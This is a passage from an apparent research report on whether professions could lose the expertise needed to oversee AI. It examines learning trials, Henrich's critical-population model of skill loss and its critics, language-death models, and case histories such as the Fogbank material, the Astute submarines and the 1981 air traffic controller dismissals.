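None of the trials above directly tests Lovett's claim that people who have only worked alongside AI miss the errors in fluent reports. To test it, researchers would have to train one group by having them do a task and another by having them review AI output, then plant errors in new output and compare how many each group finds.

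The school trial comes closest, because GPT Base was often wrong. Bastani and colleagues asked it for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times and compared its error rate with the students' marks. Their estimates imply that GPT Base raised practice marks by about 36 points out of 100 on problems it always solved correctly. This gain shrank by about 4.5 points for every 10-percentage-point increase in its rate of faulty reasoning. On a problem where its reasoning was always faulty, GPT Base users would score about 9 points below students who had only books.

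Students who noticed the chatbot's faulty answers and went back to their notes should have done about as well as the students with only books, but most apparently did not notice or did not go back. These students were still learning the material, so the result can't show whether an expert who has stopped practising would miss the same errors. The chatbot's reasoning errors explained little of the exam loss, so Bastani and colleagues attribute it to reliance on the tool.

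Among the programmers, the gap between the groups was largest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can find and diagnose faults in code, and smallest on questions about reading code. This fits Lovett's view, since oversight of AI-written code depends on finding faults, and the control group had practised doing so. But the comparison by question type was exploratory, and the trial had only 26 people in each group.

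AI can also help people acquire the skill to check its work. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a trial with 274 participants, in which learners who received mathematics hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent, compared with 1.85 per cent for those without help. In a trial of 968 people that Fan reviews, Kumar and colleagues had participants practise empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them, and found a gain of 0.98 standard deviations. In both trials the learners did the work themselves and the AI gave comments or hints, much as GPT Tutor did.

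If AI tutors could train experts without human teachers, they would add to the outside inflow. In the worked model of a profession, even a modest inflow removes the collapse threshold. GPT Tutor is not evidence that AI tutors can train experts this way, because it relied on teachers who knew the solutions and the common mistakes. Hints written entirely by ChatGPT don't need such teachers, but they work only in subjects where the AI is reliable. Learners might also pick up from the AI the same errors they would later have to catch.

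It is less clear that a better interface can make up for missing skill. Liao and Sundar found that people trusted a misleading assistant less when its interface involved them in verification, but they did not measure whether people found the errors. DeVerna and colleagues found that imperfect AI fact-checking made people worse at telling true headlines from false ones while they used it. A second AI system might catch more of these errors, but people who depended on it would still lack the capacity for oversight.

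### What trials of individuals leave out

People in these trials use AI for anywhere from minutes to a semester, and most of the tests come immediately afterward. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) reports that no study has measured the same people's attention or writing ability over several years of AI use. Some studies cover longer periods but don't randomly assign access to AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers eleven quarters of use on a commercial learning platform after ChatGPT's release, comparing problems that are more and less susceptible to AI. The colonoscopy study, which compares unaided detection before and after AI was introduced, also lacks random assignment.

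The participants were mostly students and online workers, and none was an expert who had used AI for years. They used chat assistants, which they had to question. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss of learning with coding agents, which can do a task without such an exchange. Trials with the systems that professionals use in 2026 could therefore find larger effects, or smaller ones, since experts have more skill to begin with and might use the tools differently.

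A longer trial of the same kind would still not locate a collapse threshold. It would assume that one participant's treatment does not affect another's result, a condition Trattner lists for his own proposed trial. This assumption fails where trainees depend on the remaining experts to teach them. In the trials, the teachers, textbooks and graders stay the same however many participants use AI. To vary the human-run share, researchers would have to assign AI to a different fraction of institutions in each of several separate professions and follow them until newcomers trained under those conditions became the teachers.

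## Group size and the loss of skills

Anthropologists have studied how a skill fares when fewer people are left to learn it from, which trials of individuals can't show. Some of the small societies they studied lost useful skills even though no machine had replaced those skills. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) made an early and influential argument that a skill needs a critical number of people, in trying to explain what happened to the technology of Aboriginal Tasmanians.

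Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, they found about 4,000 people with a toolkit of some 24 items. The Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of these tools and hundreds more, including nets, barbed spears and boomerangs. The Tasmanians had once made some of the tools they now lacked. At Rocky Cape, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen by 4,000 years ago. Bone tools vanish from the record about 3,500 years ago.

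Henrich doubts that the cold climate made these tools useless. The people of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, lived in similar conditions and used bows, nets and barbed harpoons. But there were at least twice as many of them, and they had contact with larger groups to the north.

### The critical number of learners

In the model, N learners each try to copy the most skilled person in the group. A typical learner ends up worse than that person by an amount α, but the results vary with a spread β, and a few lucky or inventive learners end up better. Henrich describes these results with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail toward high skill.

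Because of that tail, the average learner does slightly better than the typical one and falls short of the person they copied by α − βε, where ε is about 0.577. The most skilled of N people, in turn, is on average β ln N above the group's average, since a larger group is more likely to include someone exceptional. Adding the gain from copying the best person to the loss from copying badly gives the change in average skill per generation:

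−α + β(ε + ln N).

The gain and the loss cancel at the critical number of learners,

N* = exp(α/β − ε).

The ratio α/β measures how hard a skill is to learn. For a skill with α/β = 7, the critical group size is about 616 people. A larger group improves the skill from generation to generation, while a smaller one gradually loses it. Each one-unit increase in α/β multiplies the critical size by 2.7.

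| Difficulty of the skill, α/β | Learners needed to keep it |
|---|---|
| 5 | 83 |
| 6 | 227 |
| 7 | 616 |
| 8 | 1,674 |
| 9 | 4,550 |

Henrich estimates that Tasmania had about 800 relevant learners, after leaving out children and older adults and assuming that men and women learned different skills. By the formula, 800 learners can keep skills with an α/β ratio of up to about 7.3 and will lose harder ones. This would explain why Tasmanian stone tools improved a little while bone tools disappeared. However, the figure of 616 is only an illustration, because Henrich has no measured values of α and β. He hopes that experimental archaeologists will estimate them.

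In the model, average skill improves slowly above the threshold and declines slowly below it, with no sudden drop. With α/β = 7, a group of 500 loses 0.2β of average skill per generation and a group of 308 loses 0.7β. There is also no hysteresis, because the change in skill doesn't depend on its current level. If the group grows past the threshold of 616 again, it starts to improve from whatever level it is at.

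Henrich takes the number of learners as given, whereas in the worked model of a profession that trains its own successors, a shortage of experts causes a further shortage. He notes that population size and skill probably affect each other. If people gave up a skill as the group got worse at it, the two models would behave more alike.

### A head count instead of a share

This difference greatly affects whether partial restraint would work. In the worked model, with its default numbers, the critical human-run share is 47 per cent whether a profession has 400,000 members or 4,000. In Henrich's model the threshold is a number of people rather than a share. If only 1 per cent of a profession of 400,000 kept working without AI, those 4,000 people would be more than six times the critical number of 616, whatever the other 99 per cent did.

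Small professions would have a much smaller margin. In the UK, 616 people would be 14 per cent of consultant radiologists. A specialty with 500 members worldwide would be too small to keep a skill of this difficulty even if none of them used AI.

The 4,000 must also learn from one another. If they worked in 100 isolated groups of 40, every group would be far below the critical number and would lose 2.7β of skill per generation. Contact between groups can make up for small numbers. *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* (2023) found in simulations of Central African hunter-gatherers that groups could keep useful skills even as their population shrank, as long as they adopted skills from distant groups at least as fast as they lost them. Hospitals that keep people reading scans unaided would therefore need to exchange trainees and teachers, especially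 if they are few and far apart.

The formula also assumes that every learner can find and copy the best person. A trainee radiologist learns mostly from the consultants in a few departments. If trainees can compare only a handful of teachers, thousands more elsewhere help them much less than the formula predicts.

Even a well-connected group of 4,000 would lose some skills. It could keep skills with a ratio of up to about 8.9, compared with 13.5 for the full 400,000. Ordinary competence would survive, but the hardest skills would decay, and overseers may need those most because they have to catch the errors that a capable AI system still makes. The group would also be too small to check the work that 400,000 people used to do.

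### Evidence from islands and hunter-gatherers

Oceania offers a natural comparison because its islands differ greatly in population and the sea limits contact between them. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, compared the fishing tools of ten island groups around the time of early European contact. They counted the kinds of tools and scored each tool by its number of working parts. For example, a stick for prying clams off a reef scores 1 and a baited bamboo crab trap scores 16, according to the science writer Matt Ridley.

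Islands with more people had more kinds of tools and more complicated ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. A population 250 times larger had a toolkit only about five and a half times larger. The islands in between show a rough upward trend, with no population size at which the toolkit suddenly shrinks. Ten cases are too few to rule out a sudden drop, and a smooth trend is also compatible with Henrich's model, because if each skill has its own critical population size, a shrinking population loses its skills one after another.

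Mark Collard and his colleagues found no link between population size and toolkits in a sample of 34 hunter-gatherer societies. Several of their studies found instead that toolkits were more complex in riskier environments, which makes sense if people put more work into their tools when a failed hunt could mean starvation. But among 40 farming and herding groups, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* that larger populations did have richer and more complex toolkits.

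Kline and Boyd object that tests on continents don't test the theory fairly, because neighbouring groups exchange ideas and nobody had measured how much. A band of 300 people that regularly meets other bands may be learning from thousands. The same problem would arise with professions. The number of radiologists in a country is a poor measure of the pool they learn from if they train abroad and read the same journals as radiologists elsewhere.

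### Experiments with small groups

Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because researchers decide who can learn from whom. In 2013 the biologist Maxime Derex and his colleagues had 366 male students play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Players saw how to draw an arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, then tried to copy or improve them over repeated attempts. Science News' *Bigger numbers, not better brains, smarten human cultures* reports that larger groups developed more effective designs and were less likely to let a design deteriorate or to lose one of the two.

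Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the larger groups had done worse. Derex, Beugin and colleagues replied that researchers can analyse such data by individual or by group, and that their conclusions must match that choice. Both sides could be partly right, because the best design in a group of 16 may be better than the best in a pair even if the larger group's typical member is no more skilled. Oversight depends on the best performers if hospitals can send them the difficult cases, but on typical performers if every hospital relies on its own staff.

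Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) instead varied the number of teachers. Learners in each laboratory generation could observe either one or five people from the generation before, according to the review *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*. In an image-editing task lasting ten generations, learners with five teachers kept improving and learners with one did not. A second task, tying complicated knots, started with trained experts, and skill declined faster with one teacher per learner than with five.

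The knot experiment is the closest match to a profession that is losing its teachers, and it shows a difference in the speed of decline. In another experiment, Kempe and Mesoudi had 80 people solve jigsaw puzzles, alone or in groups of three, and let each generation see the previous one's attempts. The groups of three made more progress over four generations.

These experiments support the idea that access to more people helps a group keep and improve its skills. They can't identify a critical group size, since they compare only two to four sizes between 1 and 16. Their tasks also take minutes to learn, whereas a radiologist needs years to learn the job and can look things up.

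### The dispute over Henrich's model

The most thorough critique of the theory is by Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They first dispute the assumption that everyone copies the best person. Ethnographers report that people in small-scale societies learn mostly from their parents, at least at first. In simulations where learners copy only a parent, or copy whatever most people do, larger populations don't retain more skill than smaller ones. If learners copy someone at random, size matters only within a certain range.

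Vaesen and colleagues also reject the idea that people whose skills decline must turn to simpler tools. Skill depends on practice, so a smaller group can spend more time learning. It could also accept slightly worse results or trade with its neighbours. The point about practice applies well to professions, since a hospital with fewer gifted trainees can train them for longer. But this works only while the hospital pays for that time, and several models of AI and hiring predict that employers will pay for less training.

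They argue that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have given up. Making one involved breaking a long bone and grinding the end, which is easier than weaving baskets or building bark canoes, both of which Tasmanians continued to do. If so, a shortage of skilled teachers can't explain the loss, because the harder skills should have disappeared first. Henrich's longer list includes tools that Tasmanians may never have had. One archaeologist, whom Henrich cites, suggests that the fish bones on the island came from the stomachs of seals.

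Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that had tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation. Only two, including Kline and Boyd's, supported an effect of population size. Vaesen and colleagues think even these two may have detected an effect of specialisation, because larger societies have more specialists, who master harder skills through longer practice.

Professions are specialised, so this point affects how far the theory applies to them. If long practice by a few specialists sustains difficult skills, a small group of radiologists who read scans unaided all day might preserve more skill than a large group who do it occasionally.

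Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that the theory concerns how many people share information, which a census doesn't measure, and that the negative studies mostly covered well-connected groups. They added that other models make similar predictions without assuming that everyone copies the best person.

Henrich and colleagues also defend the assumption that learners copy the most skilled person. In Henrich's original paper, learners may copy that person only part of the time and their parents otherwise. Skill then changes more slowly, but the critical population size stays the same. Population size stops mattering only if learners copy nobody but their parents. Henrich and colleagues cite evidence that people often learn from their parents first and then from someone more successful. Aka foragers in Central Africa, for example, learn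 from great hunters.

The claim that the critical number stays the same holds only if children copy their parents with no average loss of skill. If children made the same errors as other learners, and half of all learning came from parents, only half the group would be copying the best person. There would still be a threshold, but the critical number would roughly double.

Henrich and colleagues deferred their discussion of Tasmania to a separate paper and wrote that little depends on a single example. That seems a fair defence of the general theory, but Tasmania was the main case of a population that supposedly fell below its critical number.

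The two sides still disagree. Read and Andersson (2020), in *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution*, maintain that Henrich's mechanism works only if skill is implausibly high, and that all the data on hunter-gatherers favour environmental risk as the explanation. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, a 2022 review, accepts that larger and better-connected societies have more complex cultures, with caveats such as learning becoming harder as knowledge accumulates.

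The effect of having more teachers to learn from looks fairly well established, at least in the laboratory. It is much less certain that a sharp critical number exists, and its value for any modern profession is unknown, so it would be a mistake to tell a profession of 400,000 that 616 holdouts are enough.

### Languages

Languages also disappear when too few people pass them on, and the best-known model of the process has a threshold in the share of speakers. In *Modelling the dynamics of language death*, Abrams and Strogatz (2003) assume that the rate at which people switch to a language rises with its relative status, meaning its social and economic advantages, and with the fraction of people who speak it, raised to a power a. They fitted the model to data on languages such as Welsh, Scottish Gaelic and Quechua and found that a was about 1.3.

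If a is greater than 1, one of the two languages always dies out. A language survives only if

(x/(1 − x))^(a − 1) > (1 − s)/s.

When two languages have equal status, the threshold is half the population. With a = 1.31, a language with a status of 0.45 needs about 66 per cent of the population to survive, and one with a status of 0.4 needs 79 per cent. The threshold depends on a language's share of the population rather than its total number of speakers, so a language with a million speakers can die out while one with ten thousand survives. The threshold is hard to see in the data because the fitted curves fall smoothly over decades.

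The prediction that one language must die comes partly from leaving out people who speak both. Mira and Paredes (2005) added a bilingual group in *Interlinguistic similarity and language death dynamics* and found that two languages can coexist indefinitely if they are similar enough, as Galician and Spanish are. A doctor who uses AI on most days but regularly reads scans unaided is roughly like a bilingual speaker.

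The comparison is limited because a language becomes less useful as others stop speaking it, whereas a radiologist can read a scan just as well if nobody else can. A share threshold of this kind would apply to professions mainly if employers stopped creating jobs for unaided work once most of their competitors had.

### Endangered crafts

Traditional crafts have lost most of their practitioners to machines, so they show the last stages of losing a skill. Heritage Crafts, a British charity, has published a Red List of Endangered Crafts since 2017. It classes a craft as critically endangered if it is at serious risk of no longer being practised, for reasons such as a shrinking number of makers, few training opportunities or no way to pass on the skill. An endangered craft still has enough makers to teach the next generation, but there are serious concerns about its future. The criteria set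 no minimum number of makers or market share.

The UK charity Heritage Crafts listed 17 of 169 crafts as critically endangered in the 2017 edition of its Red List of Endangered Crafts. In 2023 it listed 62 of 259 as critically endangered and another 84 as endangered. The critically endangered share rose from 10 to 24 per cent, but this overstates the decline because the charity had added crafts to the list, some of which were already at risk.

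Many of the critically endangered crafts have only a handful of makers, far below any critical number in the table above. They may survive because they are easier to learn than they look, or because new makers can study old objects and books. Alternatively, the quality of the work may be declining, as Henrich's model would predict, but the list does not measure quality. Extinct crafts can also be revived. The 2017 edition listed sieve and riddle making as extinct, and a maker has since taken it up.

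The Red List records a slow decline as old makers retire and few people replace them. As with radiologists, a head count over a few years can't rule out a threshold.

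## Case histories of professions that stopped practising a skill

The endangered crafts lost their practitioners because demand for the whole trade declined. In the cases below, none of which involved AI, a profession survived but gave up one skill or lost most of its skilled people at once, and someone later needed the skill again. These cases are better documented than the crafts, because hospitals count operations and governments audit projects that go wrong.

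### Vaginal breech birth

About one baby in 25 is breech, or head up, at the end of pregnancy. A midwife or doctor with particular skills can deliver a breech baby vaginally, and the alternative is a caesarean section. *Revisiting the management of term breech presentation* reports that vaginal breech births had already been declining for decades when the Term Breech Trial appeared in 2000. That trial, the largest randomised study of the question, found fewer deaths and serious injuries among babies whose mothers had planned a caesarean. Within a few years the British and American colleges of obstetricians recommended a planned caesarean for every woman whose single baby was still breech at term.

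*The feasibility of team care for women* reports that over 96 per cent of babies who stay breech in the UK are now born by caesarean. A hospital with 3,000 births at term a year would have about 120 breech babies, and at that rate fewer than five would be born vaginally. If the staff of every shift shared those births, most midwives and trainees would go years without attending one. As a result, many clinicians finish their training with little or no experience of these births and little opportunity to gain it afterwards, as *Women's experiences of planning a vaginal breech birth in Australia* describes.

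Hospitals still need the skill because some breech babies go undetected until labour. *Learning Breech Birth in an Upright Position Is Influenced by Preexisting Experience* warns that a breech birth can surprise any obstetrician, for example when labour is very fast, and that handling it badly has disastrous consequences. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, these obstetricians must respond to an emergency with a skill they rarely practise.

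The trial itself may have measured a skill already in decline. Critics argue that some participating hospitals had too little expertise in breech delivery, and the trial's researchers acknowledged that some labours were poorly managed. If the critics are right, inexperience caused part of the danger, and the trial's result then reduced experience further. Huang and Vishnoi's model of a learner contains the same feedback loop. But inexperience may not explain the whole difference in outcomes. According to *Impact of implementation of a breech clinic in a tertiary hospital*, a 2015 Cochrane review found that the odds of death or injury after a planned caesarean were 0.3 times those after a planned vaginal birth (95 per cent confidence interval 0.2 to 0.6). Most of the cases in that review came from the Term Breech Trial, so it is hardly an independent check.

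Professional bodies in Britain, France and Canada and the international federation of obstetricians now support vaginal breech birth as an option, but practice in the UK has not followed. Conditions have only partly returned to what they were before the trial, so this apparent hysteresis may have other causes. The trial's findings still influence doctors and parents, obstetricians fear lawsuits, and some women would choose a caesarean even if an expert in breech birth were on duty. The caesarean rate therefore can't show how much of the change is due to lost skill.

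Attempts at revival suggest hospitals can rebuild the skill on a small scale. In the UK's OptiBreech project, health service staff with extra training were able to attend most planned breech births, even at sites with minimal experience, if their managers let them work flexibly. *The feasibility of team care for women* suggests that the approach works best where a specialist midwife and a lead obstetrician support a dedicated clinic. The study tested only whether staff could be present, which is much easier than matching the results of an earlier generation. Low numbers also push breech births into a few specialised centres, which gives staff there more practice and staff elsewhere less.

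### Open aortic surgery

An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery that can burst. Surgeons used to repair one in the aorta, the body's largest artery, by opening the abdomen and sewing in a graft. Over the past two decades they have increasingly used endovascular repair instead, inserting the graft through a small opening and guiding it through the blood vessels.

Surgical trainees had fewer cases to learn from as open operations became less common. *Vascular Anastomoses and Dissection*, a simulation course for surgical trainees, cites a 2016 study that found the volume of every major type of open vascular surgery fell by 54 to 83 per cent from 1999 to 2012. The American body that accredits training still expects general surgery trainees to become proficient in some of these operations.

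*Simulation-Based Training in Aortic Aneurysm Surgery* recommends that a centre treating aneurysms carry out at least 30 repairs a year, at least 15 of them open. If a centre with three trainees just met this standard, the trainees could average at most five open repairs a year each, and that would leave none for the qualified surgeons to keep up their own skill.

Trainees seem to notice the shortage. *The endovascular performance spectrum of vascular surgery departments in Germany* describes a survey by Dalsing and colleagues in which American vascular trainees rated their own competence. Only 46.9 per cent considered themselves very competent in open surgery on the abdominal aorta, compared with 68.8 per cent for endovascular aortic repair and 78.1 per cent for carotid endarterectomy, an open operation to clear an artery in the neck. The weakness therefore seems to lie in open aortic surgery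 rather than in open surgery as a whole. Most of these percentages match whole numbers of people out of 32, so the survey was probably small, and trainees' confidence is a poor measure of their skill.

The open operations that remain are also harder to learn from. According to *Beyond Volume Metrics*, surgeons now use open repair largely for patients who have complex anatomy or for whom an endovascular graft would not work or last. *The Capability Transfer* predicts the same problem for firms that use AI. Aziz (2015), in *Vascular Surgery Trainees Still Need to Learn How to Sew*, warned that poorer training and more complex operations could together lead to poor results for patients.

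One hospital avoided this by continuing to do both operations. *Operation time and clinical outcomes for open infrarenal abdominal aortic aneurysms* reports that the centre split its cases about evenly between open and endovascular repair for two decades. Its open-surgery results stayed stable even though its patients became older. The study covers only one centre, so it can't show what happened in hospitals that gave up open repair, but it shows that a hospital can keep a skill while most of its peers give it up.

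Comparisons between hospitals suggest that patient outcomes depend on how many cases a hospital treats, but they don't establish a single minimum. *Beyond Volume Metrics* cites a German study by Trenner and colleagues, who found fewer deaths and complications in hospitals that treated more than 30 aneurysms a year and put the best volume at about 75 planned cases. The paper, which comes from a small-to-medium volume hospital, questions the push to send every patient to a large centre. These figures are for individual hospitals, so they can't establish a threshold for the profession.

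Surgeons in Denmark have mostly moved from open hernia repair to keyhole methods. *Who will repair the next open inguinal hernia?* reports that 40 departments still performed the standard open repair in 2025. Four of them did more than 100 a year, and nearly half did fewer than 20. Repeat operations after open repair have increased significantly in the past five years, although the results of hernia surgery overall have not visibly worsened. Repeat operations may have increased because surgeons have lost skill, or because they now reserve open repair for patients whose hernias are more likely to return.

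How cases are spread across departments matters as well as the total. Eighteen departments that each did 15 open repairs a year would do 270 in total, enough for two departments to do more than 100 each. Henrich's model of skills in small populations supports the same conclusion.

### Air traffic control after the 1981 strike

In August 1981 President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 American air traffic controllers for striking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had employed about 16,200, so it lost roughly two thirds of them within days. Surgeons fell out of practice over decades because they preferred an alternative, but the FAA wanted its controllers' skill back immediately. This case therefore gives a better idea of how fast a determined employer can rebuild.

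New controllers start by handling traffic in a limited area while they train for the rest. To reach "full performance level", or certification for every position in an area, they need instruction from controllers who already have it. After the strike, those controllers were also needed to direct aircraft. In 1986 the GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, advised the FAA to restrict air traffic until it had enough fully certified controllers. The GAO's consultant, the Flight Safety Foundation, concluded that the system was less safe than before the strike, although most of the controllers and managers the GAO surveyed rated safety as adequate or better. In 1987 the GAO reported that some facilities could not provide adequate coverage and qualified instructors even with more overtime.

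The number of certified controllers recovered slowly. GAO's *Aviation Safety* reported 10,800 in September 1990, nine years after the strike. That was about 2,400 fewer than before the strike, or 82 per cent of the old level. About 45 per cent of candidates were failing training. The total number of controllers recovered sooner. GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1991) put it about 700 below a goal of 18,300, well above the 16,200 of 1981. Counting all controllers instead of only certified ones would have made the recovery look complete too early. An FAA report dates full recovery to mid-1992, almost eleven years after the strike.

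Certification may also have hidden gaps in skill. In a GAO survey published in 1989, most controllers considered newcomers' training inadequate in emergency procedures, bad weather, holding patterns and the use of backup systems. Controllers rely on this training when equipment fails, so it matters most for overseeing an automated system.

The FAA's controller workforce stayed far above the tipping point in the worked model of a profession that trains its own successors. With every training post open, the tipping point is 6 per cent of the profession's old size, and about 30 per cent of the controllers remained. The model also greatly overestimates the recovery time. It predicts that going from 30 to 82 per cent takes about 55 years, because it never trains more people than a full profession needs for replacement. The FAA took nine years, assuming certified controllers fell in the same proportion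 as the total. A single employer that recruits far above the replacement rate can therefore rebuild much faster than the model predicts, provided that enough instructors remain.

The delay was also partly a choice. Thousands of dismissed controllers still had the skill, but when the GAO asked, over 60 per cent of the workforce and 85 per cent of managers at the largest facilities opposed rehiring any of them. The old staffing level is also an imperfect benchmark, because the FAA believed in 1981 that it had more controllers than it needed. But traffic then grew, which made the shortage worse than the head count suggests.

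### Nuclear weapons and Fogbank

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that nuclear weapons designers, like surgeons and controllers, learn much of their job by watching and doing, even though their field seems to consist of physics and blueprints. They wrote that if designers stop working and have no successors to learn this tacit knowledge from them, nuclear weapons will have been uninvented in an important though qualified sense. A country that wanted the weapons again would have to do something closer to inventing them than to copying them.

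They based the argument on the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections. In a summary for The Independent, they wrote that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory during the Second World War because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

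The Nth Country Experiment gives some reason for doubt. An American weapons laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources, and Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how they succeeded. But they produced only a design on paper, and MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument is mainly about the work of turning a design into a weapon that people trust.

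Fogbank is a better test of the argument. It is a classified material in the W76, a warhead carried by American submarines. A plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it from 1975 to 1989, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the warheads, needed Fogbank again when it began a programme to refurbish them in 2000. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) reports that the NNSA had kept few records of the process, that almost all the expert staff had retired or left, and that only a small pilot plant survived.

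The NNSA planned to open a new plant in March 2005 and spend two years relearning how to make Fogbank. The plant opened about a year late, and in March 2007 the final batches of material turned out to have problems. The first refurbished warhead was ready in September 2008, a year behind schedule. The GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, of which $22 million went on fixing production, $23 million on a substitute material and $24 million on keeping the assembly plant ready. Over those years, estimates of the whole programme's cost ranged from $2.1 billion to $6.2 billion, so the setback added between 1 and 3 per cent.

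Lost knowledge was only part of the problem. The GAO blamed poor management of a known risk, and noted that the plant's late opening matched the one-year delay almost exactly. The NNSA had also stopped experiments in the pilot plant for lack of money, and in 2000 it had dropped work on a substitute because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. The agency had already learned from an earlier project that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

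The NNSA rejected the idea that it had forgotten how to make FOGBANK. In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency says that any complex new production line runs into difficulties, but concedes that retirements made this one harder. It also says that the new material is at least as good as the old. The Center adds that the agency had been producing it successfully since spring 2008, nineteen years after the original plant stopped.

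*Curating the Stockpile*, by Nukewatch, a group that campaigns on nuclear weapons, cites an article in which Los Alamos explains the recovery of Fogbank, and attributes the trouble to an impurity. If the original staff had not known that the impurity mattered, they couldn't have taught this to their successors, and retaining them would have helped only because their old routine happened to work. Nukewatch also says that advocates of a new type of warhead had used the loss of Fogbank to argue for replacing old weapons instead of refurbishing them. Those advocates had a reason to exaggerate the loss, and the NNSA had a reason to play it down.

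### Britain's Astute submarines

British submarine building is the case closest to a failure of oversight, because the government lost its ability to judge the builder's work while the builder was losing its ability to do it. The shipyard at Barrow built all but three of Britain's first 26 nuclear submarines. When the Cold War ended, the government abandoned an ambitious design for the next class and started again with a cheaper one, which became the Astute class. The American research organisation RAND studied the consequences for the Ministry of Defence in *Learning from Experience* (2011).

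When design work on the Astute submarines began in earnest in 1997, almost twenty years had passed since the design of the previous class. The yard's workforce had fallen from more than 13,000 to about 3,000, and many suppliers had left the industry. Building surface ships in the meantime kept some people employed, but it did little to maintain submarine skills and took designers away from Astute when the new work arrived.

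The shipbuilders also lost tacit knowledge. Earlier workers had used sparse drawings and relied on years of experience to decide how to put a submarine together. New design software produced detailed instructions, which confused workers used to the old method, and few designers in Britain knew the software. By August 2002 the programme was more than three years late.

The ministry had meanwhile given up much of its own expertise. For earlier classes it had acted as the main designer and kept about 50 people at the yard to check the work. For Astute it passed those responsibilities to a contractor that had never designed a submarine, cut its staff at the yard to four, and called the policy "eyes on, hands off". Officials had assumed that skilled people would move from government to industry, but many had already retired or changed careers. For several years the ministry could not tell how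 far behind the project was.

Rebuilding the skill required foreign help. In 2003 the ministry brought in about 100 designers and managers from Electric Boat, an American submarine builder, about a dozen of whom worked at Barrow. They adapted the software, helped produce the drawings and taught the yard to assemble submarines in sections, and one later became project director. The ministry also increased its own staff at the yard to more than 30. The navy commissioned the first boat in August 2010. It was delivered 57 months late, and by 2009 the contract's estimated cost was £1.35 billion, or 53 per cent, above the original price.

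Lost skill doesn't explain all of this. The yard changed owners three times in less than five years. The contract paid for lengths of pipe installed, so workers fitted pipes before the design was complete and later had to tear them out. Negotiators had also pushed the price below the ministry's own estimate, so part of the overrun was money the project would have needed anyway. RAND doesn't separate these causes or conclude that governments should always avoid gaps. A government must weigh the cost of a restart against the cost of paying designers and shipbuilders in years when it doesn't need submarines.

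### Chess and Go

Chess and Go players have kept their skill even though machines now outperform every human at both games. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players, in 2016. Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a superhuman Go program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves rose significantly after such programs appeared. Memorised openings probably explain some of the improvement, but players also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and those moves were better than earlier new moves.

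People kept playing because the demand for human play had never depended on its being the best available. Spectators want to see people compete and amateurs play for pleasure, so new players arrive without any employer having to train them. Tournament rules forbid help from a computer during a game, so every serious game gives players unaided practice and would expose anyone who had come to depend on a computer. Between games, players study with programs that can tell them which moves were mistakes. The GPT Tutor students in the Turkish school trial worked in a similar way.

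Radiology has no equivalent of the audiences who create demand for unaided play in chess. A hospital pays for a correct reading, and a patient rarely cares whether a person could have produced it alone. If software reads scans more accurately than radiologists, a regulator or a public payer would have to create demand for unaided practice. Feedback is also harder to get, since a chess program can evaluate a move at once, while a missed tumour may come to light years later.

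Chess is also a poor precedent for oversight. Grandmasters are stronger than before, but they can't correct the best programs, which have improved much more. Preserving human expertise may therefore be enough for people to take over when an AI system is out of service, but not enough for them to catch a working system's errors.

### What recovery cost

| Case | How far practice fell | What made rebuilding hard | Recovery |
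|---|---|---|---|
| Vaginal breech birth | Caesareans for over 96% of persistent breech babies in the UK | Few births to learn on, few experienced staff | Small programmes |
| Open aortic surgery | Open vascular operations down 54–83%, 1999–2012 | Few cases, and harder ones | None overall, though some centres kept the skill |
| US air traffic control | About two thirds of controllers dismissed | Too few certified instructors | Almost 11 years |
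| Fogbank | Production stopped in 1989 | Plant gone, few records, staff retired | A year late, $69 million extra |
| Astute submarines | Yard staff cut from over 13,000 to about 3,000 | Lost designers, suppliers and government overseers | First boat 57 months late, contract 53% over its price |

The FAA, the NNSA and the British ministry all recovered the skill once they were determined to, so these cases count against the idea that a profession permanently loses a skill it stops practising. But recovering the skill was harder than losing it. For Fogbank and Astute, a new budget did not bring back the people or the routines, and the FAA needed a decade of mass recruitment to replace controllers it had dismissed in a few days. This supports a mild form of hysteresis, in which restoring the old conditions is not enough without extra time, money or help.

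The cases do not show hysteresis in the strict sense, in which experts keep disappearing even after every training post has reopened. Slow recovery alone is not evidence of a threshold, because the worked model recovers slowly even without one. A case would demonstrate a collapse threshold only if a serious attempt to rebuild the skill had failed for lack of teachers. Vaginal breech birth comes closest, but the evidence in favour of caesareans still discourages its practice, so the low numbers don't prove a shortage of teachers.

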